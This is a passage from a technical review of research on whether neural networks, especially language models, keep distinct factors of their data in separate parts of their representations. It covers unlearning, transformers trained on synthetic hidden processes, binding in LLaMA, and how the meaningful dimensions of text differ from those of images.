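Most of the evidence that separation is useful comes from correlations across models. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, instead trained language models to differ in separation. Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. If the chosen knowledge shares much of the network with the rest, removing it should damage the rest.

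Six models with 254 million parameters each were trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up about 3.7% of the text. In every layer, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units were reserved for biology. The training method, Selective Gradient Masking, lets biology articles update only these reserved parameters. For a random tenth of the other articles, it switches the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the network learns to do without them. The remaining articles update all parameters as usual. Each model used this method for a different final share of training: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

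To check the effect of masking, Wybitul and colleagues averaged each article's final-layer vectors and measured how far the biology articles lay from the others. More masking moved the two groups further apart on all three measures, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. They then applied three standard unlearning methods to every model. The table compares the damage to non-biology knowledge in the most separated models and in the model trained without masking, measured when the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4.

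| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage in the most separated models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Makes predictions worse on biology text and better on other text | about 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | Trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their original values | about 1.3 times lower |
| Representation misdirection | Pushes internal vectors for biology text in random directions and holds the others in place | about 4 times lower |

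All six models had the same data and unlearning methods, so neither can explain the differences. The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent, where the models fell into the same two groups as in the measurements of separation. For weight divergence regularization, the differences were within the range of error. Representation misdirection did very little damage to any model, so a fourfold reduction is small in absolute terms. The model with 20% masking also did about as well as the most separated ones.

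Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may have changed more than separation. The most obvious alternative explanation is that the method concentrates biology in a few parameters, which could make it easier to remove even if the distance between the vectors had no effect.

"Entanglement" also has a different meaning here. RAVEL tests whether two attributes of the same city occupy separate parts of one vector, while this experiment measures the distance between vectors for different articles. Two topics can be far apart even if the model mixes every attribute within each of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that how a text model organises its knowledge affects how precisely one can edit that knowledge, but only indirect evidence that separating colour from size, or country from language, would also make edits more precise.

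## Sequence models trained on data with known hidden factors

Nobody has a complete list of the factors behind Llama2-7B's training text, and many of the known ones, such as a city's country and its language, depend on one another, so it is hard to predict how a model should store them. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Transformers learn factored representations* by generating the training data from five hidden processes. They could then calculate in advance what separated and mixed representations would look like, and compare both with what small transformers learned.

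### Five processes behind every token

Each process produces one symbol per step. Three of the five are copies of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then produces the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.2, so a symbol is only uncertain evidence about the state. The other two processes, called Bloch Walk, have four symbols each. Their memory is described in a form taken from quantum physics, because no finite set of ordinary hidden states could generate the same sequences.

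The five symbols at each step combine into a single token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, each with its own number, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433. In a numbering that Shai and colleagues give, token 347 stands for the symbols 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3, and token 348 for 0, 2, 2, 0 and 3. The transformer receives only the token numbers and learns to predict the next one.

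Tokens 347 and 348 have three symbols in common, but their numbers do not reflect this. The transformer therefore cannot simply preserve a separation already in its input, as CLIP's text encoder could with captions.

### Joint and factored geometries

To predict the next token as well as possible, a model has to keep track of how likely each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. For one Mess3 process, this belief consists of three probabilities, which start at 1/3 each. After the symbol 0 they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and after a second 0 they are about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13. Because they always add up to 1, any two of them determine the third, so every possible belief is a point in a two-dimensional triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. The equivalent for a Bloch Walk process is a point in a disc, which is also two-dimensional.

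A model could store beliefs about all five processes in two ways. A joint representation tracks every combination of hidden states. With three dimensions of memory per process, that takes 3⁵ = 243 numbers, which vary in 242 dimensions because of the same constraint on their total. A factored representation keeps five separate beliefs, each in a plane at right angles to the others, and needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. The gap grows quickly with the number of processes:

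| Processes | Joint dimensions | Factored dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |

The factored version is the arrangement that Uselis and colleagues derived for image encoders, with the factors additive and orthogonal.

A smaller case shows when the cheaper form is good enough. Take two processes, each in state A or B. Suppose that the first is in A with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6, and that the two are independent:

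| | Second in A | Second in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in A | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| First in B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The joint form stores the four inner numbers. The factored form stores only 0.9 and 0.6, but loses nothing because multiplication recovers the four inner numbers. If the evidence instead showed that both processes were in the same state without showing which one, the four inner numbers would be 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. The factored form would then store 0.5 and 0.5, as it would for two unrelated processes about which nothing is known, and would lose the connection between them.

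The factored form is therefore lossless as long as the beliefs remain independent as new tokens arrive. Shai and colleagues call the processes conditionally independent if, once the token is known, the belief about each process can be updated without reference to the states of the others. They prove that if the processes meet this condition, beliefs that start independent stay independent after every token.

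The processes may still influence one another. In one experiment, the researchers arranged them in a chain, so that the symbols of earlier processes changed the rules of later ones and the processes' states became correlated. But each token determines all five symbols, so an observer who knows the rules can still update the five beliefs separately. Trager and colleagues' theorem about CLIP relies on a similar condition, with the image in place of the preceding tokens.

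### Eleven dimensions instead of 135

The main transformer had four layers, used a vector of 120 numbers for each token, and was trained on sequences of eight tokens. Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variance in its final-layer vectors. During training this number fell below ten and then settled at 11. The expected number is 10 for the factored geometry and 135 for the joint one. (The joint figure is below 242 because some dimensions vary very little.) In the chain experiment, the number settled at 10.

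A model with 120 numbers per token has no room for the 242-dimensional joint geometry, so this result alone is weak evidence about what transformers learn when either form would fit. Larger models with 480 numbers per token provide stronger evidence, because they had room for all 242 dimensions and still learned the factored form.

A linear regression on the model's vectors recovered the beliefs about all five processes accurately. This result is also consistent with both geometries, because adding up the rows and columns of a joint table yields the separate beliefs, and addition is a linear operation. Shai and colleagues therefore varied the symbols of one process at a time, held those of the other four fixed, and found the directions in which the vectors changed. The five sets of directions had 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so the processes shared few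 directions. Before training, the separate total was much larger than the pooled one because the processes shared many.

These counts cannot show that the subspaces are perpendicular, since two lines at 60 degrees also span two dimensions. A more direct measure is an overlap score that runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 if one subspace contains the other. The overlap between the planes spanned by each process's two main directions fell sharply during training in all ten pairs, leaving the planes nearly orthogonal. The minor directions, which account for relatively little of the variance, did not show the same drop and still overlap somewhat.

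Separation begins in the token embedding, a table with one learned vector per token that the model looks up before the first layer. The trained table had about 12 important dimensions, as expected if each hidden symbol has its own part of the vector. The three symbols with three possible values need two dimensions each, and the two with four values need three each, which gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. The vector for token 347 is then roughly a sum of five vectors, three of which also occur in the sum for token 348. The table had no such structure before training.

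In Llama2-7B, by contrast, interventions on a city's country failed in the earliest layers. The two results are compatible because a synthetic token fully determines its symbols, while a language model has to retrieve a city's country from what it has learned about the name.

### Noise that makes factoring costly

Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer would still separate the processes if doing so made its predictions worse. They replaced some tokens with random ones, at rates from 0.1% to 50%.

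The replacements connect the beliefs about different processes. In the earlier example of two processes with states A and B, all four combinations are equally likely. Each process now produces the symbol for its current state 90% of the time, and half of all tokens are replaced with random ones. A token that stands for "A, A" is good evidence about both processes if it is genuine, and evidence about neither if it is random. After this token, the probability that both processes are in A is 0.53, and the probability for each process separately is 0.70. A factored representation would multiply the separate probabilities to get 0.49, losing the information behind the 0.04 difference.

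At every noise level, the models first compressed their vectors to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% random tokens, the final geometry was almost the same as without noise. With 10% or more, the models then gradually expanded into more dimensions and their predictions improved. Even at 50%, the spread of variance over dimensions ended up closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

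Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factored representations. The early compression is good evidence that separate beliefs are easier to learn than correlations between them, but weaker evidence for a bias towards factoring itself. The separate beliefs provide most of the achievable improvement in prediction and the correlations add only a little, so any method that learns the most useful information first would pass through a similar stage. The published results with noise are also mostly counts of dimensions, which do not show whether the ten dimensions are the same five planes found in the noise-free models.

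The result partly replicated in recurrent networks. About 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in a simple recurrent network with 32 units, but one with 64 units needed about 16. LSTMs, the type of network in Zhang and colleagues' sentence VAEs, spread the variance over more dimensions even with 32 units. Linear regression recovered all five beliefs from every network. A recurrent network with 256 units had room for the joint geometry but still came closer to the factored one.

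Small recurrent networks can evidently keep several factors apart, although some of the sentence VAEs that failed were LSTMs of the same size. The training tasks differed. Predicting the next token requires a network to remember whatever helps predict later tokens, whereas a sentence VAE's decoder could score almost as well as possible while ignoring the representation.

### Planes instead of coordinates

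These transformers represent each factor in a plane that need not line up with the coordinates, whereas the β-VAE trained on dSprites represented most factors with one coordinate each. The result is therefore evidence for subspace separation in sequence models, but not for axis-aligned separation.

Rotation is the closest parallel among the image findings, since it also took up two coordinates, though for a different reason. A Mess3 process needs two because the transformer has to represent the probabilities of three states, which sum to one. It stores probabilities rather than a single value because the symbols give only partial information about the state, whereas a dSprites image shows the object's shape and size directly.

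Shai and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders assume every concept would have its own perpendicular direction if the model had enough dimensions. But the three states of a Mess3 process are the corners of a triangle, not perpendicular directions. Distances inside the triangle are meaningful because nearby points lead to similar predictions. A method that looks for single directions may split the triangle's plane into several features, none of which corresponds to the factor.

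Theory and experiment agree much more closely here than in image encoders, where additive factorization left about half the variation unexplained. But the data were built to satisfy the theory. The vocabulary was tiny, the main sequences had eight tokens (sequences of 33 and 101 gave similar results), and the five processes accounted for everything in the data apart from chance. The experiments also left out two kinds of test that were important for images. They did not test whether separation helps with new combinations of symbols, because all 432 combinations were part of the training distribution. They also did not replace the contents of a plane to see whether the model's predictions changed accordingly.

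Shai and colleagues expect large models to separate factors too, because a joint representation of everything in ordinary text would be far too large to store. This is a good reason to rule out a complete joint representation, but not one that is only partly separated.

### Looking for the same geometry in real language models

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for belief triangles without labels. The method groups sparse autoencoder features whose directions lie in a common subspace, then checks whether each group's activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. On a small transformer trained on a 432-token process with five hidden parts, it recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61.

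The method produced 13 candidates in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. A candidate passed the main test if the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five passed on at least one of two sets of examples, and none of three randomly assembled control groups did. One of the five seems to track grammatical person, with corners for first, second and third person. It also had the highest score for steering the model's text, at 0.42, but a control group reached 0.36. Its predictive advantage held near the corners but disappeared in the interior, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

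In a more controlled test, researchers build the factors into the text. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) wrote documents of 48 short sentences such as "The lamp is bright." The language switched between English and German every three sentences, and the topic switched between house and field every four. The two factors were the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic switch, each with the values 0, 1 and 2. These counts never appear in the text, so a model has to infer them.

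In ten pretrained models, the researchers estimated a plane for each count from the average vectors for its three values. They then removed one plane and trained new probes on what was left. The table shows the probes' average accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

| | Count since language change | Count since topic change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 89.7% | 48.6% |
| Its own plane removed | 42.6% | 39.9% |
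| The other plane removed | 88.8% | 48.1% |

Removing a plane therefore damaged one count and barely affected the other. The representation was also close to additive. A sum of one vector per count accounted for about 90% of the variation among the nine average vectors, one for each combination of the two counts' values. The chance level is high with so few combinations, and the sum still accounted for about 50% when the labels were shuffled.

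However, the planes were not orthogonal. The angle between them averaged 54 degrees, compared with 80 degrees for unrelated planes, and each plane contained some information about the other plane's count. One likely reason is that both factors measure the time since an event. When Zhang and Marin-Llobet pooled six types of event, a single common plane recovered 78.5% of the information in the separate planes. The five processes that Shai and colleagues studied had no such quantity in common.

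Moving a vector within a plane from one value's average to another's changed the probe's output to the new value 94% of the time. But moving the language count from 1 to 2 had no consistent effect on whether the model predicted that the next sentence would be in English or German. The effect was larger than that of an equally large shift in the topic count in only five of the ten models. The models' predictions did depend on the switching schedule, so they must have used some information of this kind. Since the researchers changed only one token's vector at a middle layer, the models may have relied on copies elsewhere. The factors in these natural-language documents can be read separately, but there is no evidence yet that changing them separately controls the models' predictions.

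Hong et al. (2026), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a more positive result for concepts that a model must infer from a few examples in its prompt. When the hidden concept was a number, they found low-dimensional subspaces whose geometry reflected it. They conclude that both small and large models separate and use such concepts.

### The fractured-representation view

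In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training tends to produce the opposite of a factored representation. They call a representation fractured if the network has several unconnected ways of doing the same thing. They call it entangled if changing one of these also disturbs something unrelated, as when adjusting hair colour in an image generator alters the background foliage.

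Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout to draw the same skull, and the two pictures are practically identical.

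Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the bred network, but only in the final layer of the trained one. Changing a single weight in the bred network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing any weight in the trained network distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network might contain separate factors along directions that do not line up with its individual neurons. The network's principal components were also disordered. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The trained network's picture still fell apart, while the bred network's picture still varied in recognisable ways.

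That answers the objection for this network, but its training did little to encourage separation. The network learned one fixed picture in which neither the mouth nor the eyes ever varied, and training rewarded only the right colour at each pixel. In the data of Shai and colleagues, each process varied across a huge number of sequences, so tracking each one separately was useful. Kumar and colleagues themselves suggest that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation. The comparison also favours the bred network, because people chose its ancestors partly for how well they varied.

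For language models, most of the evidence is behavioural. In all three trials of each question, GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may have acquired one general method of counting, or may simply have covered more cases with separate methods, and that correct answers are consistent with both. Elhelo and colleagues found that OLMo-2-7B uses partly different components for the same fact in different question formats, which is more direct evidence of fracture.

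The two views conflict less than they seem to. Shai and colleagues measured what a network's vectors store, while Kumar and colleagues were mainly concerned with how its weights compute the result. A language model could store a city's country in one distinct subspace and still compute it in several unconnected ways. Shai and colleagues cite their results as a reason for optimism, and the results do show that gradient descent on a fixed objective doesn't always entangle factors. But Kumar and colleagues don't claim that it does, and neither experiment shows which outcome is more common in models trained on ordinary text.

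### Separating words from their relations

None of these experiments tests whether separation helps a text model with new combinations. Researchers have studied this with artificial tasks such as SCAN, in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. In the "jump" version, the training data include "walk twice" and many similar commands, but "jump" appears only by itself. The network must then translate commands such as "jump twice".

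*Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization* (2021) traced failures on such tasks to representations that mix up different relations in a sentence. In a small demonstration, the model had to predict one of two relations, and the researchers marked the words relevant to it so that the model could encode each relation separately. Accuracy on new combinations was 100% for one relation and 97% for the other. The full model, Dangle, recomputes its encoding of the input for each output word. In *Real-World Compositional Generalization with Disentangled Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Zheng and Lapata (2022) reduced the computation required by recomputing only part of the encoding, and only at intervals. They report better generalization on existing tasks and on a machine translation test built from naturally occurring combinations.

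*When Does Disentanglement Enable Compositional Generalization?*, listed at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, adds a mathematical argument. It divides the encoder's representation into one part for the basic words, or primitives, and another for the relations between them. If the two parts are mixed, the decoder can exploit coincidences in the training data that don't hold for new combinations, such as a word that only ever occurs alone. The paper derives an upper limit on the error for new combinations, with an added penalty for mutual information between the two parts.

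Less shared information lowers the upper limit on errors, but a network with a high limit may still make few errors. A network with a penalty of zero may still fail, because the other terms may be large. Liang and colleagues' network, for instance, received perfectly separate factors and still failed to draw new combinations of them.

DisentangledLSTM has an encoder with two fixed blocks, one for words and one for relations. Extra labeled classification tasks train each block for its role. At test time, Scaffolded Inference uses a grammar to break each command into parts. With four support examples, the system reached 99.2% accuracy on the "jump" version of SCAN, compared with 38.3% for a similar LSTM without these additions.

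The gap is large, but separation is only one of several possible causes. The labels give the network information that an ordinary LSTM lacks, and a grammar that breaks up "jump twice" already does much of the composition. Lepori and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for images because they also tested separation on its own.

The paper also reports a correlation of about 0.9 between the mutual information gap and accuracy across four versions of the task. With only four data points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The metric also doesn't quite match the theory, which concerns two blocks of coordinates, while the mutual information gap is designed for one coordinate per factor. Preliminary results on COGS, a benchmark closer to natural English, show a similar advantage over the ordinary LSTM.

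In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a related limit on the extra error that new combinations can cause. They change one component of the input at a time and score how consistently the network's intermediate representations respond. The limit gets smaller as this score approaches its maximum of 1. Because the score does not depend on single coordinates, it would be better suited than the mutual information gap to the planes that Shai and colleagues found.

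## Why the meaningful dimensions of text may differ from those of pictures

The experiments so far mostly chose factors that suit pictures, such as colour and position, or factors that suit sentences, such as tense. The two lists overlap little, even for a picture and a sentence about the same event, such as a photograph of Ana handing over the red car she sold to Ben and the sentence "Ana sold Ben the red car."

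| Property | Photograph | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angle and lighting | fixed | absent |
| Where Ana and Ben stand | fixed | open |
| Shade of red, make of car | fixed | open |
| Names of the people | usually absent | fixed |
| Sale, gift or loan | open, since a handover of keys fits all three | fixed |
| Who is the seller | open or a guess | fixed |
| Tense | absent | past |
| Speaker's attitude | at most a hint in the framing | neutral, but "palmed the car off on Ben" would be critical |

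Many photographs can fit the same sentence, and vice versa. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) states that images contain spatial and textural detail that text captures only in part, while text can express abstraction and negation, which images cannot. Text also differs from pictures in five other ways that affect how researchers can measure separation, though most of these are differences of degree.

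### Factors that some sentences leave out

"Ana sold Ben the car" has no value for colour, and some sentences in the POS corpus have no adverb, so researchers have to decide how to score sentences with missing values.

One remedy is to count "not mentioned" as a value, but a coordinate can then get a positive score for colour without distinguishing red from blue. Suppose half the sentences mention one of four equally common colours and the other half mention none. The colour factor then has an entropy of 2 bits, with 1 bit for whether the sentence mentions a colour and, on average, 1 more for which colour it is. A coordinate that registers only whether there is a colour word provides 1 of the 2 bits, so it scores 0.5 for colour.

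The other remedy is to drop the sentences that don't mention a colour. The remaining sentences are longer on average and more likely to contain other optional details, so factors that were independent may become dependent. Photographs of streets would raise the same problem, since some contain no car. Image benchmarks avoid it by putting the same kinds of object in every picture.

### Values with no steps in between

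Tense and similar factors are discrete, which led Mercatali and Freitas to use discrete variables and also affects the tests. When researchers gradually change one coordinate of an image model, the picture changes gradually too. A text decoder may produce the same sentence over most of the range and then switch to another word, so a coordinate can seem to have no effect if the change is too small.

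Many discrete values also have no natural order, which matters if a score relies on linear regression. Suppose one coordinate is −1 for green, 0 for red and 1 for blue. If a researcher numbers the colours red 1, blue 2 and green 3, a straight line fitted to the three points explains only 25% of the variance. If the numbering is green 1, red 2 and blue 3, the line explains 100%. The coordinate determines the colour in both cases. A classifier that treats the colours as unordered categories avoids this problem.

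The meaningful dimensions of text are more often discrete than those of pictures, but both include discrete and gradual ones. For example, shape is discrete in the dSprites image dataset, while politeness and the strength of an opinion vary gradually in text.

### Factors that imply one another

If a city is in France, it is almost certainly in Europe. Such links between attributes may be one reason why interventions on Llama models could not separate a city's country from its language. They also distort scores such as the mutual information gap. Suppose there are four equally common countries, two on each of two continents, and a representation has one coordinate for the country and another for the continent. Both coordinates determine the continent, so the gap for continent is 0. The continent coordinate gives half the information about the country, so the gap for country is 0.5. The average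 is only 0.25, even though each coordinate represents only one attribute.

Dependence between factors is not peculiar to text. Tall people tend to have long feet, so height and foot length vary together in photographs. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 VAEs to find out what such links do to image models. They chose two factors, c₁ and c₂, and sampled training pictures with a probability proportional to

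```
exp( −(c₁ − α c₂)² / 2σ² )
```

where α adjusts for the factors' different ranges. A small σ keeps the pairs close to a straight line, and an infinite σ makes the factors independent. The table gives an entanglement score, which is higher when two factors are harder to separate in the representation.

| Linked factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Independent | Typical other pair, σ = 0.2 |
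|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Stronger links produced more mixing on all three datasets, though the effect was large only on Shapes3D.

A VAE can fit the data better by mixing correlated factors, because its prior treats the coordinates as independent. Suppose half the objects are small and half are large, and 90% of the time small objects appear at low angles and large ones at high angles. A model with one coordinate per factor would generate all four combinations equally often, which worsens its fit by 0.37 nats per picture. A model with one coordinate for size and another for whether the angle matches the size can fit the data exactly, because size and matching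 are independent, but the angle then depends on both coordinates. Träuble and colleagues prove that when continuous factors are dependent but the prior treats the coordinates as independent, only an entangled representation can achieve the best possible fit.

The damage was mainly to axis-aligned separation. In the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2, one coordinate tracked size and angle increasing together, and another tracked departures from that pattern. This resembles the 45-degree rotation of the four coloured shapes. A linear regression trained on only 100 labelled pictures reduced the average entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, which suggests that the factors still had largely separate directions. The model could also reconstruct pictures with combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data.

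These remedies may work less well on text. The linear correction failed for some factors without a natural order, such as colour, where a small neural network did better. Training on pairs of pictures that differ in one factor was more reliable and often gave a perfect DCI score. In text, Paris and Berlin are such a pair for country, because they are in different countries but on the same continent. Hardly any two cities share a country but not a continent, so almost no pairs isolate the continent.

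### Who sold the car to whom

"Ben sold Ana the red car" has the same words as "Ana sold Ben the red car" but swaps the buyer and seller. "Ben bought the red car from Ana" also puts Ben's name first, but Ana is still the seller. Who the seller is, which name comes first, and whether the word "Ana" appears are therefore three different factors.

Assigning each property to the right object or person is known as the binding problem. It arises with pictures too, as CLIP's failures with swapped colours showed, but a picture gives a direct clue because the red pixels are in the same place as the car. A language model has to work out from the wording which property belongs to which object.

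Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, investigated how LLaMA, a family of text-only models, does this. A typical prompt stated that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked for one person's city. They proposed that the model adds a marker, which they call a binding ID vector, to each name and each country:

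```
vector for the country  =  f(France)  +  b(first pair)
vector for the name     =  g(Alice)   +  d(first pair)
```

To answer a question about Alice, the model would look for the country whose marker matches hers. If so, swapping the countries' markers alone should make the model answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second markers by averaging over 500 samples. They then added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, and did the same for the names. The table gives the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy, counting the original pairing as correct.

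| Markers swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of markers reversed the answers, and swapping both sets restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong causal evidence of additive factorization in a text-only model, but one of the two factors encodes which items belong together, not a property of France or Alice.

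The markers also worked across topics. In a version with three people, markers estimated from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own markers and 33% for guessing. Although the pairs are discrete, the markers lie in a continuous space. Feng and Steinhardt could blend markers into new ones that also worked, and the model confused markers that were close together.

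The prompts were simple templates, and one question-answering task used a different mechanism. Later studies also complicate the account. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace that mainly encodes the order in which items appear, and showed that changing it alters the binding. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the vectors to other positions barely mattered, if the vectors already encode the order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that order reliably identifies only items near the beginning or end of the context. For items in the middle, the models also use the associated word and a direct pointer to the answer.

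As with CLIP's captions, the factors to score are therefore roles and properties of particular objects, such as "seller" or "colour of the car". If researchers test additivity on the vectors of individual words, they also need to include the markers as a factor. Otherwise, variation due to the markers will count as unexplained when they calculate R².

### Words that change meaning with their neighbours

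A word's meaning can change with its context. "Red" covers different shades in "red car", "red wine" and "red hair", and "Ana sold Ben on the idea" involves no sale. If researchers testing additive factorization use words as labels, "light" gets a single vector that averages over light suitcases and light paint. A model that correctly distinguishes weight from colour will then have a lower R² than one that does not. Trager and colleagues' "black friday" example produced an error of this kind in CLIP.

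Labelling the meaning instead of the word avoids this problem but requires human judgement. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, for example, provides ratings of how strongly ambiguous English words relate to the senses and to bodily actions in particular contexts.

Context affects judgements about pictures as well. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a task in which people see photographs of three objects and pick the odd one out. They might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. The form of the input can matter too. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) used a similar task with objects that were unusual in either colour or shape. A model's preference between the two depended on whether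 it received pictures or text, and the pattern reversed when there were only three objects. So even a model that separates colour from shape in both pictures and text may give them different importance in each.

### Which dimensions models learn from text

A model cannot separate a factor it has not learned. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 dimensions and compared the results with human ratings. Seven dimensions, such as emotional arousal and concreteness, are not tied to a particular sense or body part, six concern the senses, and five concern actions with parts of the body. The table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

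| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on dimensions closely related to vision, such as how easily people can imagine a thing. How strongly a dimension relates to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between those two models, but only 26% between PaLM and Gemini. Images may well have helped, but the newer models also differ from the older ones in other ways, and Gemini did not reach the human level on any sensory dimension.

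Ratings are also an indirect measure of what a model represents. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* that although GPT-4o-mini accepts images, its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings. After they trained it further on human ratings of about 2,400 English words, the correlation between the model's and people's patterns of sensorimotor similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.72 on other words. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58 for English words.

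That much transfer from so little data suggests that the original model already had some of the relevant information but did not use it in its ratings. The training may also have added information. A question-and-answer format helped much less. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) raises the related possibility that language itself contains a great deal of sensory information, which makes the two sources hard to separate. RAVEL's evidence is more direct, since interventions could often change the colour that text-only Llama2-7B assigned to a familiar object.

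*The Grounding Gap* (2026) also found a mismatch between output and internal representations. When 21 language models listed properties of abstract concepts, the properties reflected bodily and emotional experience differently from those people listed. But the paper used sparse autoencoders to find features related to such experience inside two Gemma 3 models.

### Comparing the dimensions behind similarity judgements

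Researchers can use the odd-one-out task to derive dimensions from choices instead of fixing them in advance. They give each object a list of non-negative numbers, most close to zero, and adjust the numbers until the similarity between lists predicts which objects people or models pair. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions that underlie human choices. Some are categories, such as food-related and animal-related, and others are visual, such as red and round.

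Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, applied the method to 1,854 objects. GPT-3.5 received names and descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision received pictures. Each model's choices yielded 66 dimensions, of which 31 for GPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. GPT-3.5 had dimensions for many semantic categories but none for colour, shape or space. Gemini had some for shape and spatial arrangement, but none for specific colours such as red.

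GPT-3.5 may represent colour even though the colour dimensions are missing. The human participants saw photographs, which make colour hard to overlook, whereas comparing the words "tomato", "milk" and "table" involves little need for it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that pictures provide perceptual information that text may not bring to mind. Their dimensions describe what the models used in this task, which may be only part of what the models represent.

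Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied image models, mainly VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. They simulated its choices using similarities between vectors in one of its last layers. These choices gave 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. Experts who did not know where each dimension came from judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic, but more often judged the network's to be visual or a mixture of the two. For example, the network's animal dimension was also high for cages and mesh. CLIP's image encoder relied on visual properties less than VGG-16 did, but more than people did.

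A test based on colour and shape may favour an image model, and one based on kinds of object may favour a text model. People relied mainly on semantic dimensions even when they compared photographs, so pictures also have meaningful dimensions that are not visual.

### The case for a shared structure

The opposing view is that these differences shrink as models improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that neural networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a common representation of the world. If so, findings about separation in image models should increasingly apply to text models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the hypothesis, reporting that separately trained vision and language models share a semantic structure that reflects fine distinctions in human judgements. *The Wittgensteinian Representation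 Hypothesis* (2026) also argues that models converge, but on the structure of language.

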